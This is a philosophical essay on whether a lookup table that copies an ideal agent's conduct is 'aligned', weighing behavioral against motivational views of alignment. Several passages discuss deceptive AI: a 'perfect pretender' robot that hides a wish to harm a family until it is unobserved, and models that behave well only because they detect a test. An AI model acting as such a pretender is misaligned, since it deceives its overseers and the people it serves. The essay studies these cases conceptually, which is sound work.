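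Danaher's ethical behaviorism resembles the behavioral view of alignment, but it is a claim about evidence. In *What Matters for Moral Status*, a reply to critics, Danaher separates what moral status depends on from how we could know that a being has it. Sven Nyholm had objected that what matters in the end is what a being can feel. Danaher answers that an ethical behaviorist can agree. He allows that an inner property such as sentience, the capacity to feel, may be what ultimately gives a being its moral status, and argues only that behavior is sufficient reason to believe that the property is there.

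Applied to alignment, the same position would be that we have sufficient reason to believe a system is aligned if it consistently acts like the ideal agent. Someone who holds the motivational view could accept this, because good conduct may be excellent evidence of good goals. The behavioral view makes the stronger claim that alignment is nothing more than good conduct.

The aligned table is also a kind of case that Danaher sets aside. A reviewer asked what we should do about a confirmed zombie, one that we knew had no experiences. Danaher replied that such confirmation is impossible, because no evidence could outweigh the zombie's behavior. But in the alignment thought experiment, we know that the table only looks up rows, so we don't have to infer from its behavior whether it weighs outcomes.

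Another difference is that Danaher counts the brain's functional operations as behavior, since scanners can observe them. By that standard, the table and the ideal agent behave differently, because the table searches a list while the agent predicts and weighs consequences. However, Danaher considers such evidence less reliable than outward behavior. He cites people with congenital hydrocephalus, some of whom behave fairly normally without brain structures that most people have, to question whether missing structures should count against a being's moral status.

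Danaher's reply to Henry Shevlin is the part of his position that best applies to the table. Shevlin imagines a deep-sea slug that behaves as if in pain, much as a more complex animal would, but does so through mechanisms in its skin, without a central nervous system. He thinks the simplicity of the mechanism counts against the slug's moral status. Danaher answers that this assumes what Shevlin needs to prove. Likewise, someone who says the table is too simple to be aligned needs to explain why simplicity matters.

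The behavioral view of alignment is stronger than ethical behaviorism. If people wrongly deny that a slug has moral status, it may suffer without anyone caring. Smids (2020) points out in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* that the opposite mistake can also do harm, because people might neglect others, or even risk their lives, for a robot that doesn't warrant it. But nobody gets hurt if the table contains nothing but rows. It is therefore more plausible that alignment consists of conduct than that moral status does.

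Smids also argues that behavior shouldn't settle the matter even when it is treated only as evidence. When a dog yelps and shrinks from a blow, we conclude that it feels pain because pain best explains its behavior. For a robot, he says, we should also consider how it was designed and what its designers intended, since these can change which explanation is best. The best explanation of the table's good behavior is that a builder copied it from the ideal agent. This is consistent with the behavioral view, which doesn't infer goals from behavior. But if the ideal agent explains why the table behaves well, perhaps the definition of alignment should also refer to that agent's goals.

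### Goals in the standard

The table might depend on the ideal agent's goals in two ways, one of which is causal. Closer To Truth's *Behaviourism's Revenge* describes the behavior of language models as causally derived from human behavior, and the table's behavior derives from the ideal agent's in a similar way. In a note added to *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah suggests that a system is not itself goal-directed if its behavior is goal-directed only because it is looking at another agent. The behavioral view is compatible with both claims, because it doesn't require the table to be the source of its good conduct.

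The other kind of dependence on goals is harder to dismiss, and it would remain even if an identical table had come about by accident. After "request, stop order, nothing", the table's stored action is to wait. In the thought experiment, this is the right action because the ideal agent would wait, and the agent is ideal partly because it has the right goals. The table would then count as aligned because it does what something with the right goals would do. The behavioral view therefore seems to need goals to define alignment, even though it doesn't require the system to have any.

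The definition might even be circular, if having the right goals just means having the goals of an aligned agent. The philosopher Tugby describes a similar difficulty for a twentieth-century theory of what it is for a system to have goals, which has roots in behaviorism. There are reasons to state the theory in terms of what a system would do in other circumstances, but it is hard to do so without making it circular, trivial or open to counterexamples. A definition of alignment that refers to conduct in every possible situation could have the same problems.

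A defender can try to say which actions are right without mentioning an agent. This is easy for the household robot, because a few rules about requests, stop orders and unfinished chores determine every row of the table. A builder could fill in the table from those rules without running the ideal agent. Waiting is then right because somebody cancelled the chore, and the ideal agent waits because waiting is right. Plato raised a question of the same form when he asked whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it.

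Chess players already use tables whose entries don't come from a player. Programmers compute the best moves for endgames with few pieces by working backward from every possible checkmate. A grandmaster might choose the same moves, but they are the best moves because of the rules of chess.

The standard could also refer to outcomes. Let *P*(*o* | *h*, *a*) be the probability of outcome *o* if the system takes action *a* after history *h*, and let *V*(*o*) be how good that outcome is for the people it affects. The right action is the one with the highest value of

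Σ *P*(*o* | *h*, *a*) *V*(*o*),

where the sum covers all possible outcomes. Suppose that clean dishes are worth 1 to the family, and that there is a one in ten chance that the stop order was a warning of some danger, in which case carrying on would do 20 units of harm. Carrying on then has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1. Waiting has a value of 0, so the row should store "wait". The function *V* may look like a goal, but it is only a ranking of outcomes, and the calculation doesn't require any system to represent or pursue it.

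Outside a toy example, it is unclear whether anyone could set a standard for right behavior without referring to an ideal agent. Deciding what counts as harmful often takes judgment, which the ideal agent supplies in the thought experiment. Block could grant his opponents a behavioral standard for sensible replies, but a defender of the behavioral view who wants a standard without an agent has to supply one, and it must cover actions as well as conversation.

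Some familiar rules also refer to the mental states of whoever follows them. Lying, for example, usually means saying something one believes to be false in order to deceive. If the table has no beliefs, it can't lie, so a rule against lying excludes none of its rows. A rule against saying anything false is too strict, since even the ideal agent will sometimes repeat a falsehood that people have told it. The builder would need something like "don't tell people things that the input history makes unlikely to be true", and would have to rewrite many other rules in the same way.

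Even if all this succeeded, the standard would still involve goals. A commenter on Shimi's 2020 argument observed that the point of alignment is to build AI that does what humans want, and that wanting already involves having goals. The household rules also involve goals, because a request expresses what somebody wants. But these are the family's goals. Claim 1 requires the robot to have goals of its own, and the rules don't require that.

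A simpler answer is that a goal that appears in the standard doesn't have to be in the system that meets it. This holds even if nobody can describe right conduct without referring to the ideal agent. For example, a chart could list, for each combination of age, weight and illness, the dose that a careful doctor who wanted the patient to recover would prescribe. The doctor's concern for the patient is part of what makes a dose correct, but every dose on the chart can be correct even though the chart has no such concern.

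This answer defends the behavioral view against the charge that it tacitly relies on claim 1. That claim is about the system's own goals, and the table can meet a standard that mentions goals without having any itself. But the view may still be circular. To avoid this, a defender has to explain what makes the ideal agent's goals right without saying that they are the goals of an aligned agent.

The behavioral view has to give up the claim that goals matter only as evidence. That claim may be true of the system's own goals. But if the standard for right behavior has to refer to the ideal agent, nobody could say which rows are right without some idea of which goals are right. We would then still need to study what an AI ought to care about, even for a machine that has no goals. Someone may also grant that every dose on the chart is correct and still hesitate to call the chart a good doctor.

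## The view that the table is not aligned because nothing in it aims at anything

On the motivational view, the table is not aligned, just as a dosing chart is not a good doctor. All the table's rows are right, but no internal goal produces its behavior.

### Block's argument applied to alignment

Block argued that his machine can reply sensibly to anything and still isn't intelligent, so sensible replies are not enough for intelligence. The parallel argument about alignment is:

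1. The table would act rightly in every possible situation.
2. The table is not aligned.
3. So acting rightly in every possible situation is not enough for being aligned.

Premise 1 is true by construction, since the ideal agent's responses settle which actions are right.

Premise 2 needs support, and Block's reasons for his own verdict apply fairly well to it. He pointed to how simple his machine's processing is, and the table's program is just as simple. It would run the same way if someone replaced every stored action with the worst one available, so nothing the program does favors good actions over bad ones. Block also held that any intelligence his machine displays belongs to its programmers. Likewise, if the robot's behavior shows concern for the family, that concern belonged to the ideal agent.

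Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, draws a similar contrast using arithmetic. A lookup table that returns "2" for "1+1" only simulates addition, while a calculator that runs an arithmetic algorithm really adds. Spizzirri thinks much of today's training produces models that only simulate moral reasoning, as the table simulates addition. Developers often train a language model to score highly with a reward model, a program that predicts which outputs people will prefer. The trained model may give ethical-looking answers because they score well, without responding to moral reasons.

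According to Spizzirri, such a system lacks "guidance control", a notion from philosophical work on free will. A system has guidance control if it recognizes the morally relevant features of a situation, reacts appropriately to moral reasons, would react differently to different reasons, and keeps coherent values across contexts. It must also do this through a mechanism of its own. The aligned table shows the outward behavior these conditions require, because its actions change whenever the moral reasons change, but its mechanism is sensitive only to which row matches.

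However, Spizzirri's reason for caring about the contrast between genuine and simulated responsiveness doesn't apply to the aligned table. Spizzirri worries that the two look the same in training and lead to different behavior in new conditions, but the table has the right action stored for every condition. Spizzirri also admits to having no criteria for distinguishing the two in a given system. We don't need any for the table, since we know how it works.

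The paper's main thesis is that a fixed specification of values becomes inadequate once it stops updating in response to the process it governs. One of its examples is an assistant that learned to ask for consent and later builds such rapport with users that they approve things they would otherwise have refused. The old rule, "get explicit approval", no longer captures what consent was for. The aligned table never updates, but it would handle this case, because an ideal agent would notice that approval no longer served its purpose, and the rows for those histories store what that agent would do next. Since every history has its own row, the table's learning consists of different actions after different histories. Spizzirri could answer that the table still has no live connection to human moral practice. That may be a reason to deny that the table is aligned, but it is not a prediction that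 the table will fail.

### Credit and safety

A defender of the behavioral view will reply that premise 2 assumes the motivational view. Block could rely on most readers to agree, before hearing any theory about why, that his machine isn't intelligent. Readers are less likely to agree about whether the table is aligned. "Alignment" is also a technical term that researchers can define to suit their purposes, so intuitions about it are weaker evidence than intuitions about intelligence.

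How plausible premise 2 seems depends on whether alignment is more like intelligence or more like safety. Calling something intelligent gives it credit, which it doesn't deserve if somebody else did all the work. A chess player who gets every move through an earpiece is not a good chess player, however many games she wins. Calling something safe gives it no such credit, so a lock that a locksmith copied from another firm's drawings is as secure as the original. The table's good conduct comes entirely from the ideal agent, which disqualifies the table if alignment is like skill at chess, but not if it is like security.

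Loyalty and security also differ in whether trying counts. A friend who tries to help and fails is still loyal, but a lock that fails to keep people out isn't secure. Alignment is like loyalty under Christiano's definition, which counts the assistant with the apples as aligned, and like security under the Singapore Consensus's working definition, which doesn't.

We can't tell from the word "aligned" alone whether a system needs goals to be aligned. Mechanics align wheels and astronomers align mirrors, though wheels and mirrors have no goals. But people have long spoken of "value alignment", which suggests that a system's values should line up with ours.

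Block's argument therefore applies well to alignment for anyone who already uses "aligned" as Christiano does, but it has little force against someone who uses the word to mean something like "safe". That person would say the table can be aligned without having goals, just as a lock can be secure without intending to keep burglars out.

### Neither aligned nor misaligned

Someone who holds the motivational view can say that the table is neither aligned nor misaligned. If alignment is a match between a system's aims and what people want, a system without aims has nothing to compare with what people want. A stone is likewise neither loyal nor disloyal to its owner, because both require aims that could favor or oppose someone. The motivational view can therefore deny that the table is aligned without implying that it is misaligned, which would be an odd thing to say about a machine that never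 does anything wrong.

This answer keeps the table apart from the perfect pretender, whose goals are bad rather than missing.

It runs into trouble with bad tables. Suppose someone takes the household robot's table and changes the stored action from "refuse" to "help" in the 341 rows whose latest input is a harmful request. The resulting robot will assist with any crime. But it has no more aims than the original table, so it isn't misaligned either. The two views classify the four systems like this:

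| System | Behavior across all situations | Internal goals | Behavioral view | Motivational view with the "neither" answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal agent | Right | Right | Aligned | Aligned |
| Aligned table | Right | None | Aligned | Neither |
| Perfect pretender | Right | Bad | Aligned | Misaligned |
| Harmful table | Often wrong | None | Misaligned | Neither |

Many people will dislike the "neither" verdict on the harmful table. Its defenders can consistently say that the table is dangerous without being misaligned, much as a car with failed brakes is dangerous without being disloyal. But their view has the strange consequence that a company could get rid of an AI's misalignment by copying the AI's behavior into a table, row by row, while everyone stayed in the same danger.

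The table also differs from a stone in that it acts. It does chores, refuses requests and obeys orders to stop, and any of these actions can help people get what they want or prevent it. A defender of the behavioral view can agree that a stone is neither aligned nor misaligned, but say this is because it has no behavior to assess.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, reach a "neither" verdict about current AI agents on purely behavioral grounds. They argue that a system can adhere to human values, whatever those are, only if its behavior expresses a coherent policy. They propose four conditions for this:

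- Rewording a situation should not change what the system does.
- As the stakes rise, its tendency to act should move in only one direction.
- It should not choose almost at random.
- It should not pick an option when everyone involved prefers another one that the relevant authorities permit.

To test this, they gave nine leading language models three dilemmas. In one, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for legal review. The researchers worded each dilemma five ways and raised the stakes in five steps, which for the leak ranged from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. They ran 10,500 trials on each model. With the stakes held constant, rewording changed how often a model acted by as much as 99 percentage points, and no model was coherent across all three dilemmas. Libert and colleagues conclude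 that agents built on language models may not yet be "the kind of object to which alignment can meaningfully apply".

A table copied from an ideal agent would presumably pass this test. It always does the same thing after the same history, so it never chooses at random, and an ideal agent would not let a school be poisoned because of the wording of a report. By this standard the aligned table is a good candidate for alignment and today's agents are not, even though some may have internal states closer to goals than anything in the table. The comparison with a stone, however, implies that the table is not a candidate. So the idea that some systems are neither aligned nor misaligned favors the motivational view only if having aims is what makes a system a candidate.

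### Acting for the right reasons

Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges inexperienced customers the same price as everyone else because honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper does what duty requires, but Kant denied that his action has any moral worth, because he doesn't do it from duty. If the reasons behind an action can matter this much, perhaps an AI that acts rightly without the right reasons is not aligned.

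The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser applied a similar idea to machines in 2015. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* summarizes their argument that it would be wrong to deploy highly autonomous weapons in war, even if they made moral decisions as well as people do, because they cannot act for the right reasons in matters of life and death. The argument draws on cases of human soldiers. A racist soldier might attack only legitimate targets but do so out of hatred, and a sociopathic soldier might follow the same rules without being moved by any moral reason. Many people would be uneasy about sending either to war. The table is more like the sociopathic soldier than the racist one, who resembles the perfect pretender.

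*Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) replies that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reason is morally preferable to actual soldiers, who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. The paper accepts that if soldiers were ideal, their reasons could justify preferring them. This concession is important because the thought experiment compares the table with an ideal agent. The reply may show that the table is better than most real agents, but not that the table has everything an ideal agent has.

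Madock, a philosopher at the University of Florida, rejects all objections that autonomous weapons lack some morally relevant property, such as reasons, respect or responsibility. Madock argues that a war in which nobody died would surely be permissible, and that autonomous weapons could in theory make such a war possible. If so, lacking the property can't be what makes deploying them wrong. Even on the original argument, the objection could be outweighed if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than people. But whether we may use a machine is a different question from whether it is aligned, and someone could be willing to use the table while denying that it is aligned.

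The table is more like a vending machine than Kant's shopkeeper, who at least has a motive. If the owner sets fair prices, the machine charges fair prices, and we can call them fair without knowing about any motives. But it would be strange to praise the machine for its honesty, because "honest" describes a seller rather than prices. On the behavioral view, "aligned" is like "fair", while on the motivational view it is more like "honest".

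Even under Christiano's definition, an aligned AI doesn't necessarily deserve moral credit. An AI that is trying to help a thief rob the neighbors is aligned with the thief but deserves no praise for it. Similarly, an employee who works only for the money can still be trying to do what the employer wants. If alignment required Kant's kind of moral worth, this employee would not be aligned, which seems too strict. The motivational view is more plausible if it requires only the right aims, whatever the reasons behind them. The table still fails this requirement because it has no aims, but Kant's shopkeeper no longer shows why aims are necessary. The example shows only that how an action comes about can matter morally, even when the action is right.

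Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, starts instead from Aristotle's distinction between virtuous people, whose feelings agree with their judgment, and continent people, who do the same things despite a contrary inclination. Zare proposes that alignment research should look for "dispositional alignment". A system has it if its good behavior comes from reasons it represents internally and continues when prompts, evaluators and incentives change.

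Zare's main argument is that good outputs under tested conditions don't reveal what produced them. A refusal in a test might come from an understanding of what is at stake, from cues that a test is under way, or from a plan to deceive. Zare still calls behavioral evaluation indispensable and holds that no claim about inner character can excuse a system that keeps causing harm. The aligned table behaves well through every change of prompt or incentive, and it fails only the proposal's requirement that a system represent reasons.

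Zare also suggests an experiment that could distinguish the table from the ideal agent. A researcher would push a system's internal states in some direction for a while, stop, and measure whether the system returns to an appropriate response by itself. A second system that behaves the same but came about differently would serve as a control. The table has no corresponding states, since a researcher could alter only its record of inputs or its rows. But the experiment would only confirm that the two mechanisms differ, which everyone already accepts. Zare notes that even recovery would not show virtue, because a vicious disposition can be equally stable.

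### Moral competence

In a paper on evaluating language models, Haas and colleagues make a related distinction between moral performance and moral competence. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, moral performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Joshua May, one of the paper's authors, says in the article that a system "producing predictions but not responding to the relevant reasons" is not competent.

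This resembles the motivational view, but UAB Reporter's reasons for testing competence are mostly practical. Before relying on an AI to allocate organs for transplant, people would want to know that it will keep giving good answers, and the paper calls competence probably the best evidence of this, so its role here is epistemic. Competence is also supposed to build public trust by showing how and why a model responds as it does.

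*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated knowledge of a language from its use in particular situations. The paper also describes a stronger sense of moral competence that applies only to agents capable of motivation, responsibility and concern for others. The table clearly has none of these capacities.

It is harder to say whether the table has competence in May's sense. One proposed test is to change details of a scenario and see which changes affect the answer. For example, it should matter whether a lie is part of planning a surprise party, but not whether someone tells it on a Monday or a Tuesday. The table would respond correctly to all such changes, because the ideal agent would. So it responds to the relevant reasons in the sense that its answers vary with them, though it never considers them.

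Tests of reasoning don't distinguish the table from the ideal agent either. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticize tests that look only at verdicts. They also score whether a model identifies the morally relevant features, weighs them, connects them to moral reasons, combines them into a coherent judgment and notices when information is missing. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) had models write rubrics for judging moral analyses, and found that leading models captured 83–89% of the considerations in rubrics that people had written. Both are better tests than counting correct verdicts, but if the table covers conversation, it also stores the ideal agent's explanations and rubrics, and would do as well as the ideal agent on both. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that useful military robots would need to interpret people's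 blame and respond to it appropriately, but a table could store those responses too.

Testing the table's outputs therefore cannot show that it lacks moral competence, just as no question could show that Block's machine lacks intelligence. Someone who denies that the table is competent has to appeal to how it works and explain why that matters when its answers could not be better.

### Serving without caring

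In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer tells a series of stories written as memoirs by humans who serve ants. In the first, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters with deep satisfaction. Then a disease starts killing the ants in large numbers. The humans don't know what to do, or even whether they should respond, so they carry on with their tasks, "not especially troubled", while the colonies collapse.

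These humans fail to help the ants when circumstances change, and their indifference explains why. If they had cared, they might have tried to find out what was killing the ants. This fits the epistemic role of goals, though it is also natural to conclude that the humans were never aligned with the ants because they didn't care about them. The aligned table would have rows for the epidemic containing what a caring agent would do.

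In another story, the humans have a strong motive of the wrong kind. They breed anteaters on farms and release them beside the colonies for the satisfaction of killing them, and some ants get eaten. Here too the bad motive leads to bad behavior. In a third story, the humans can now identify the fungus that is killing the ants, but they do no more to help than before. Conitzer remarks that it doesn't matter whether they are unhappy about the dying ants if they act the same either way. He is mainly discussing whether people could usefully instruct an AI that has options they have no concepts for, but a defender of the behavioral view would say the same thing.

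To support the motivational view, the story would need humans who do everything caring humans would do but feel nothing for the ants. The ants would have no complaint, though people treated this way might. Suppose you learned that your closest friend had never cared about you and had only followed a perfect set of instructions for friendship. Most people would feel they had lost something, even if the friend had never let them down and never would. Some would say the loss existed before they found out. If they are right, a difference that never shows in anyone's behavior can still be bad for someone, and the behavioral view's argument in the previous section depends on denying this.

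The usual answer is that we want affection from friends but don't need it from a household robot. That seems right for a robot that washes dishes, but less obvious for an AI that someone treats as a companion. Even then, one could say that the person wants to be loved as well as to have an aligned system.

### The perfect pretender

Many people find the perfect pretender a more persuasive reason to accept the motivational view than the table is. A robot that wants to poison the family seems clearly misaligned, but under the behavioral view it counts as aligned as long as it would never act on that wish.

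Defenders of the behavioral view can try to explain this reaction away. Every pretender anyone has met could have stopped pretending, so it's hard to imagine one without feeling threatened, even when we stipulate that it will behave well in every situation. Fear can't explain why anyone would deny that the table is aligned, but people also tend to feel less sure about the table than about the pretender.

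It is also hard to explain why the pretender would behave so well. Suppose the household robot wants to harm the family and is waiting until nobody can stop it. If it knows that it will run for only five steps, it has nothing left to wait for at the fifth and will act then, so at least one of its responses will differ from the ideal agent's. To match the ideal agent after all 1,364 histories, it needs a reason to hold back at the last step too, such as being convinced that someone is always watching and would undo any harm it did. Such a robot behaves well because of its bad goal, since it is protecting an opportunity that never comes. It still has the goal, just as someone who saves all their life for a house still wants one, even if they never manage to buy it.

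In a different version, some state inside the robot represents the poisoning of the family but has no effect on which actions the robot chooses. This state isn't an internal goal, because an internal goal, as defined here, has to help cause a system's choices. So the robot isn't a pretender, even though it represents something terrible, as a crime novelist's mind might.

Putnam's actors feel pain and never show it, but their case doesn't show that a goal can exist without influencing any choice, plan or thought. Pain has a feel of its own, apart from anything it makes people do. It presumably also affects the actors' thinking, because they would like it to stop and have to suppress the urge to cry out. A goal with no influence has nothing similar to make it a goal.

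In an intermediate case, the robot might spend its quiet moments planning a poisoning while its concern for the family always wins. It would then be like Aristotle's continent person. It is aligned on the motivational view as stated here, because the right goals produce its behavior. Some people who hold that view would want to exclude it, perhaps because a fault or retraining could weaken the concern and leave the wish to poison in control. Someone who holds the behavioral view can share this worry, because it is about what the robot would do after being altered.

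An example from an online forum makes it harder to say whose goals count. An AI creates a copy of Satan, ranks possible sentences by how much he would like them, outputs one at random from between the second and fifth percentiles, and then destroys the copy. Satan would hardly ever want anyone to hear these sentences, so we will assume that they are all harmless. The AI has to read his preferences directly, because if it asked him for his ranking, he could lie and place the sentences he wanted near the bottom.

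Unlike the idle picture of a poisoning, Satan's goals affect every output, but the more he wants the machine to produce a sentence, the less likely it is to do so. One person in the discussion asked whether such a system is misaligned just because it contains a Satan. Another answered that a bad motive inside a system can be real even if it is powerless. The copy of Satan certainly has bad goals while he exists, but it doesn't follow that the machine has them. The machine is malicious if a system's goals are whatever its parts want, but not if they are whatever its outputs tend to bring about. By the second standard, the aligned table might have goals after all.

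## The view that the table has goals after all

The behavioral and motivational views both accept that the table has no goals. Someone who denies this can hold that alignment requires the right goals and that the table is aligned because it has them. The goals might be in the table itself, because it behaves exactly as something with the right goals would, or in its history, because something with goals produced it.

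### Wanting as a pattern of behavior

People often predict what a system will do by assuming that it is rational, working out what it must believe and want, and expecting it to act accordingly. Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. He held that if this method predicts a system's behavior well, the system really does have beliefs.

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) compare this view with a similar one called dispositionalism. In Robert Stalnaker's version, people desire something if they tend to do what would bring it about if their beliefs were true. They believe something if they tend to do what would satisfy their desires if it were true. The definitions depend on each other, so an observer must work out a system's beliefs and desires together. Neither Dennett's view nor Stalnaker's requires any particular structure inside the system.

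A guest who doesn't know how the household robot works might watch it go back to the dishes after refusing a harmful request, but leave them alone once somebody has told it to stop. She would conclude that it wants to help the family without hurting anyone, and she could then predict what it will do after histories she has never seen. The table has this desire by Stalnaker's definition, because it is disposed to act in just the ways that would satisfy the desire.

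An older theory reaches the same result from two features of behavior, which *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) calls plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic if it reaches the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if it makes up for disturbances that would otherwise prevent that outcome. A falcon chasing its prey and a heat-seeking missile have both features. The household robot has a little of each, because it finishes a chore even if a harmful request interrupts it.

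Dennett requires that beliefs and desires explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact would. Without this requirement, some versions of his view would imply that a thermometer has beliefs and desires. The household robot might fail the requirement, since all its behavior can be predicted from four simple rules that don't refer to what it wants. A table that copied an ideal agent in the real world would be more likely to meet it, because no short list of rules would predict so much behavior. Someone with the whole table could predict everything by reading the rows, but someone with a complete physical description of a person's brain might also be able to predict that person, and this wouldn't show that the person wants nothing.

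Even so, Dennett's own view of intelligence seems to exclude the table. Block reports that Dennett, responding to an early version of Block's paper in 1978, proposed that an intelligent system must also respond sensibly without an exponential explosion, in which each further step multiplies the resources required. The household robot's table grows this way, from 1,364 rows for five steps to 1,398,100 for ten.

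Block replied that this condition is about how a system works inside, so adding it concedes his main point. He also thought the condition was ambiguous. If a system only has to put off the explosion for long enough, a table might pass. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might fail, because human thinking may also succeed only by putting it off. His first reply applies equally well to goals, because someone who says the table is too big to have desires no longer thinks the right pattern of behavior is enough to have them.

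Many philosophers think a disposition isn't enough for having a goal. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Eric Schwitzgebel's judgment that most philosophers of mind probably hold some form of representationalism, on which a belief is a representation inside the believer. One of their examples shows what the table lacks by this standard. A software agent in a simulated town has a written description that includes the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. A language model uses this description to plan the agent's days, and the agent ends up inviting every resident. Like the table, the agent is disposed to bring about an outcome, but only the agent also has a stored sentence that represents the outcome and helps cause its actions.

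Schwitzgebel's own theory is less strict. It counts dispositions to have further thoughts and experiences as well as dispositions to act. A system with only some of these dispositions is a borderline case, so the table would be a borderline case at best.

### A table that a compiler could make

It can be hard to believe that a list of actions wants anything, whatever pattern the actions follow. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, challenges a similar intuition about intelligence. He supposes that a program could accurately model a person's psychology, leaving aside conscious experience, and uses Block's example of Aunt Bertha as the person. The program reads a message, reacts to it using its stored beliefs, updates those beliefs and reads the next message. McDermott then turns the program into a lookup table using the kinds of changes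 that compilers, which translate and speed up other programs, make automatically.

The same procedure would work on a program for the household robot. Suppose this program keeps a marker that shows whether a chore is unfinished.

1. The compiler writes out the robot's five steps one after another, so that the program no longer repeats the same instructions.
2. It splits each step into branches, one for every input that could arrive.
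3. Within a branch, it knows all the inputs so far and the value of the marker. It can therefore do the rest of the calculation in advance and write down only the resulting action. In the branch for "request, harmful request, nothing", that action is "help".
4. It deletes the marker, which no longer affects anything.

The robot's resulting table has 1,364 branches with one action each. Aunt Bertha's would be far larger. McDermott estimates that an interrogator could type about 10^367 different messages at each turn, even with limits on length and vocabulary, and that an hour's conversation would need about 10^17,500 entries.

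The program's abilities stay the same throughout, so McDermott asks at what point it stops being intelligent, and he finds no plausible answer. He thinks people dismiss the table because they picture the lookup program as a clerk who finds answers without understanding them. But the lookup program only runs the table, much as a processor runs software, so we should compare the whole table with a person. This also weakens the argument that the table has no goals because the lookup program would work just as well if every stored action were terrible. A processor would run a harmful program just as well as it runs the ideal agent, and nobody concludes from this that the ideal agent has no goals.

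For goals, however, McDermott's question has a plausible answer. The marker represented an unfinished chore and helped cause the robot to finish it, and the compiler deletes the marker in the last step. If the compiler does this one branch at a time, there may be no exact moment when the goal disappears, but the goal is still gone by the end.

McDermott expects someone to object that the program had thoughts and the table has only dispositions. He answers that behaviorism failed because nobody could spell out a mental state as a list of dispositions, but that somebody could do so for a program with finitely many inputs and one hour to run. If Aunt Bertha believes that her husband's name is Herb, the table contains every effect this belief could have on the conversation. That seems right, but a complete list of a belief's effects doesn't have to contain the belief.

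The table also seems to fail a test that Block suggests. He accepts that some very strange systems think but denies that others do, because the causal relations among their states do not mirror those among ours. In the ideal agent, a belief about why someone said "stop" leads to a prediction, which leads to a decision. The table goes directly from the record of inputs to the action.

The compiler has to carry out the program's reasoning to fill in each branch, so all the reasoning happens before the table exists. This is another reason to doubt that the compiler preserves the program's mind. McDermott refuses to count a table that actors create by improvising every possible conversation, because it would only transmit the actors' thoughts. It is not obvious why a table made by running a program through every possible conversation should be different.

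McDermott claims only that nobody can rule out that the table is intelligent, and he leaves Aunt Bertha's long-term goals out of his model because she has set them aside for the hour of the test. But under his argument, anyone who attributes a property to a program but not to the table has to say what the compiler removed. This is hard to do for intelligence, since even Block cannot say what kind of processing it requires. It is much easier for internal goals, because we can point to the marker.

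### One table, opposite goals

A dispositionalist doesn't need the marker, because on that view the table's behavior is enough to give it a goal. But the dispositionalist must still say which goal. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether an observer who knew everything a person would do could tell what the person wants. They explain behavior with two components. A reward function *R* scores each action in each situation. A planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes any mistakes or biases in how the person pursues a goal. *R* and *p* together explain a policy π if *p*(*R*) = π.

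Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. They prove this in one line by choosing a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward function is. So if we know nothing about the planner, we can't infer anything about what someone wants, even from complete knowledge of their behavior.

Take the household robot's row for "request, stop order, nothing", which stores "wait". With the values assumed earlier, carrying on with the dishes was worth −1.1 to the family and waiting was worth 0. At least three explanations fit this row:

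| Explanation | Score for carrying on | Score for waiting | How it chooses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximizer of *R* | −1.1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest score |
| Minimizer of −*R* | 1.1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest score |
| Rule-follower | 0 | 0 | Waits after this history, whatever the scores |

The maximizer wants what is good for the family. The minimizer has the opposite preferences but always picks the action that satisfies them least, so it also helps the family. The rule-follower has no preferences. All three would wait, and they would also take the action listed in the table after each of the other 1,363 histories.

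This works for any policy. For every planner *p*, define an opposite planner −*p* by the rule (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). If *p* and *R* explain a policy, then −*p* and −*R* explain it too, because the two minus signs cancel:

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π.

The maximizer's reward function can be arbitrary. Suppose it gives a score of 1 to whichever action the table stores and 0 to the others. Every table maximizes a reward function of this kind, including the harmful table and one filled in at random, so saying that a table maximizes something means very little. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah says that following one particular policy should not count as a goal, but admits to not knowing how to distinguish real goals from such cases in theory.

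Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably single out the maximizer. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. By this measure, the minimizer is about as simple as the maximizer, because adding two minus signs takes very little code. The rule-follower is at most slightly more complex than any other explanation, because any explanation of the policy can generate the policy, and a little more code turns that policy into a rule-follower. These results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language that makes any favored explanation short.

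They also argue that the sensible explanation of a human being is much more complex than the rule-follower, because it has to describe many human biases. The ideal agent has no biases, so this argument doesn't obviously apply to it. Even so, simplicity cannot favor the maximizer by much, and it cannot be used to distinguish good goals from their exact opposite.

An interpreter who takes Dennett's intentional stance would reject the minimizer explanation, because the stance assumes that a system is rational, and a robot that always chose the worst means to its ends would be as irrational as possible. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this a normative assumption, one that observation alone cannot justify, but they don't object to such assumptions. People often agree about who is acting irrationally, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that they can do so only by sharing such assumptions.

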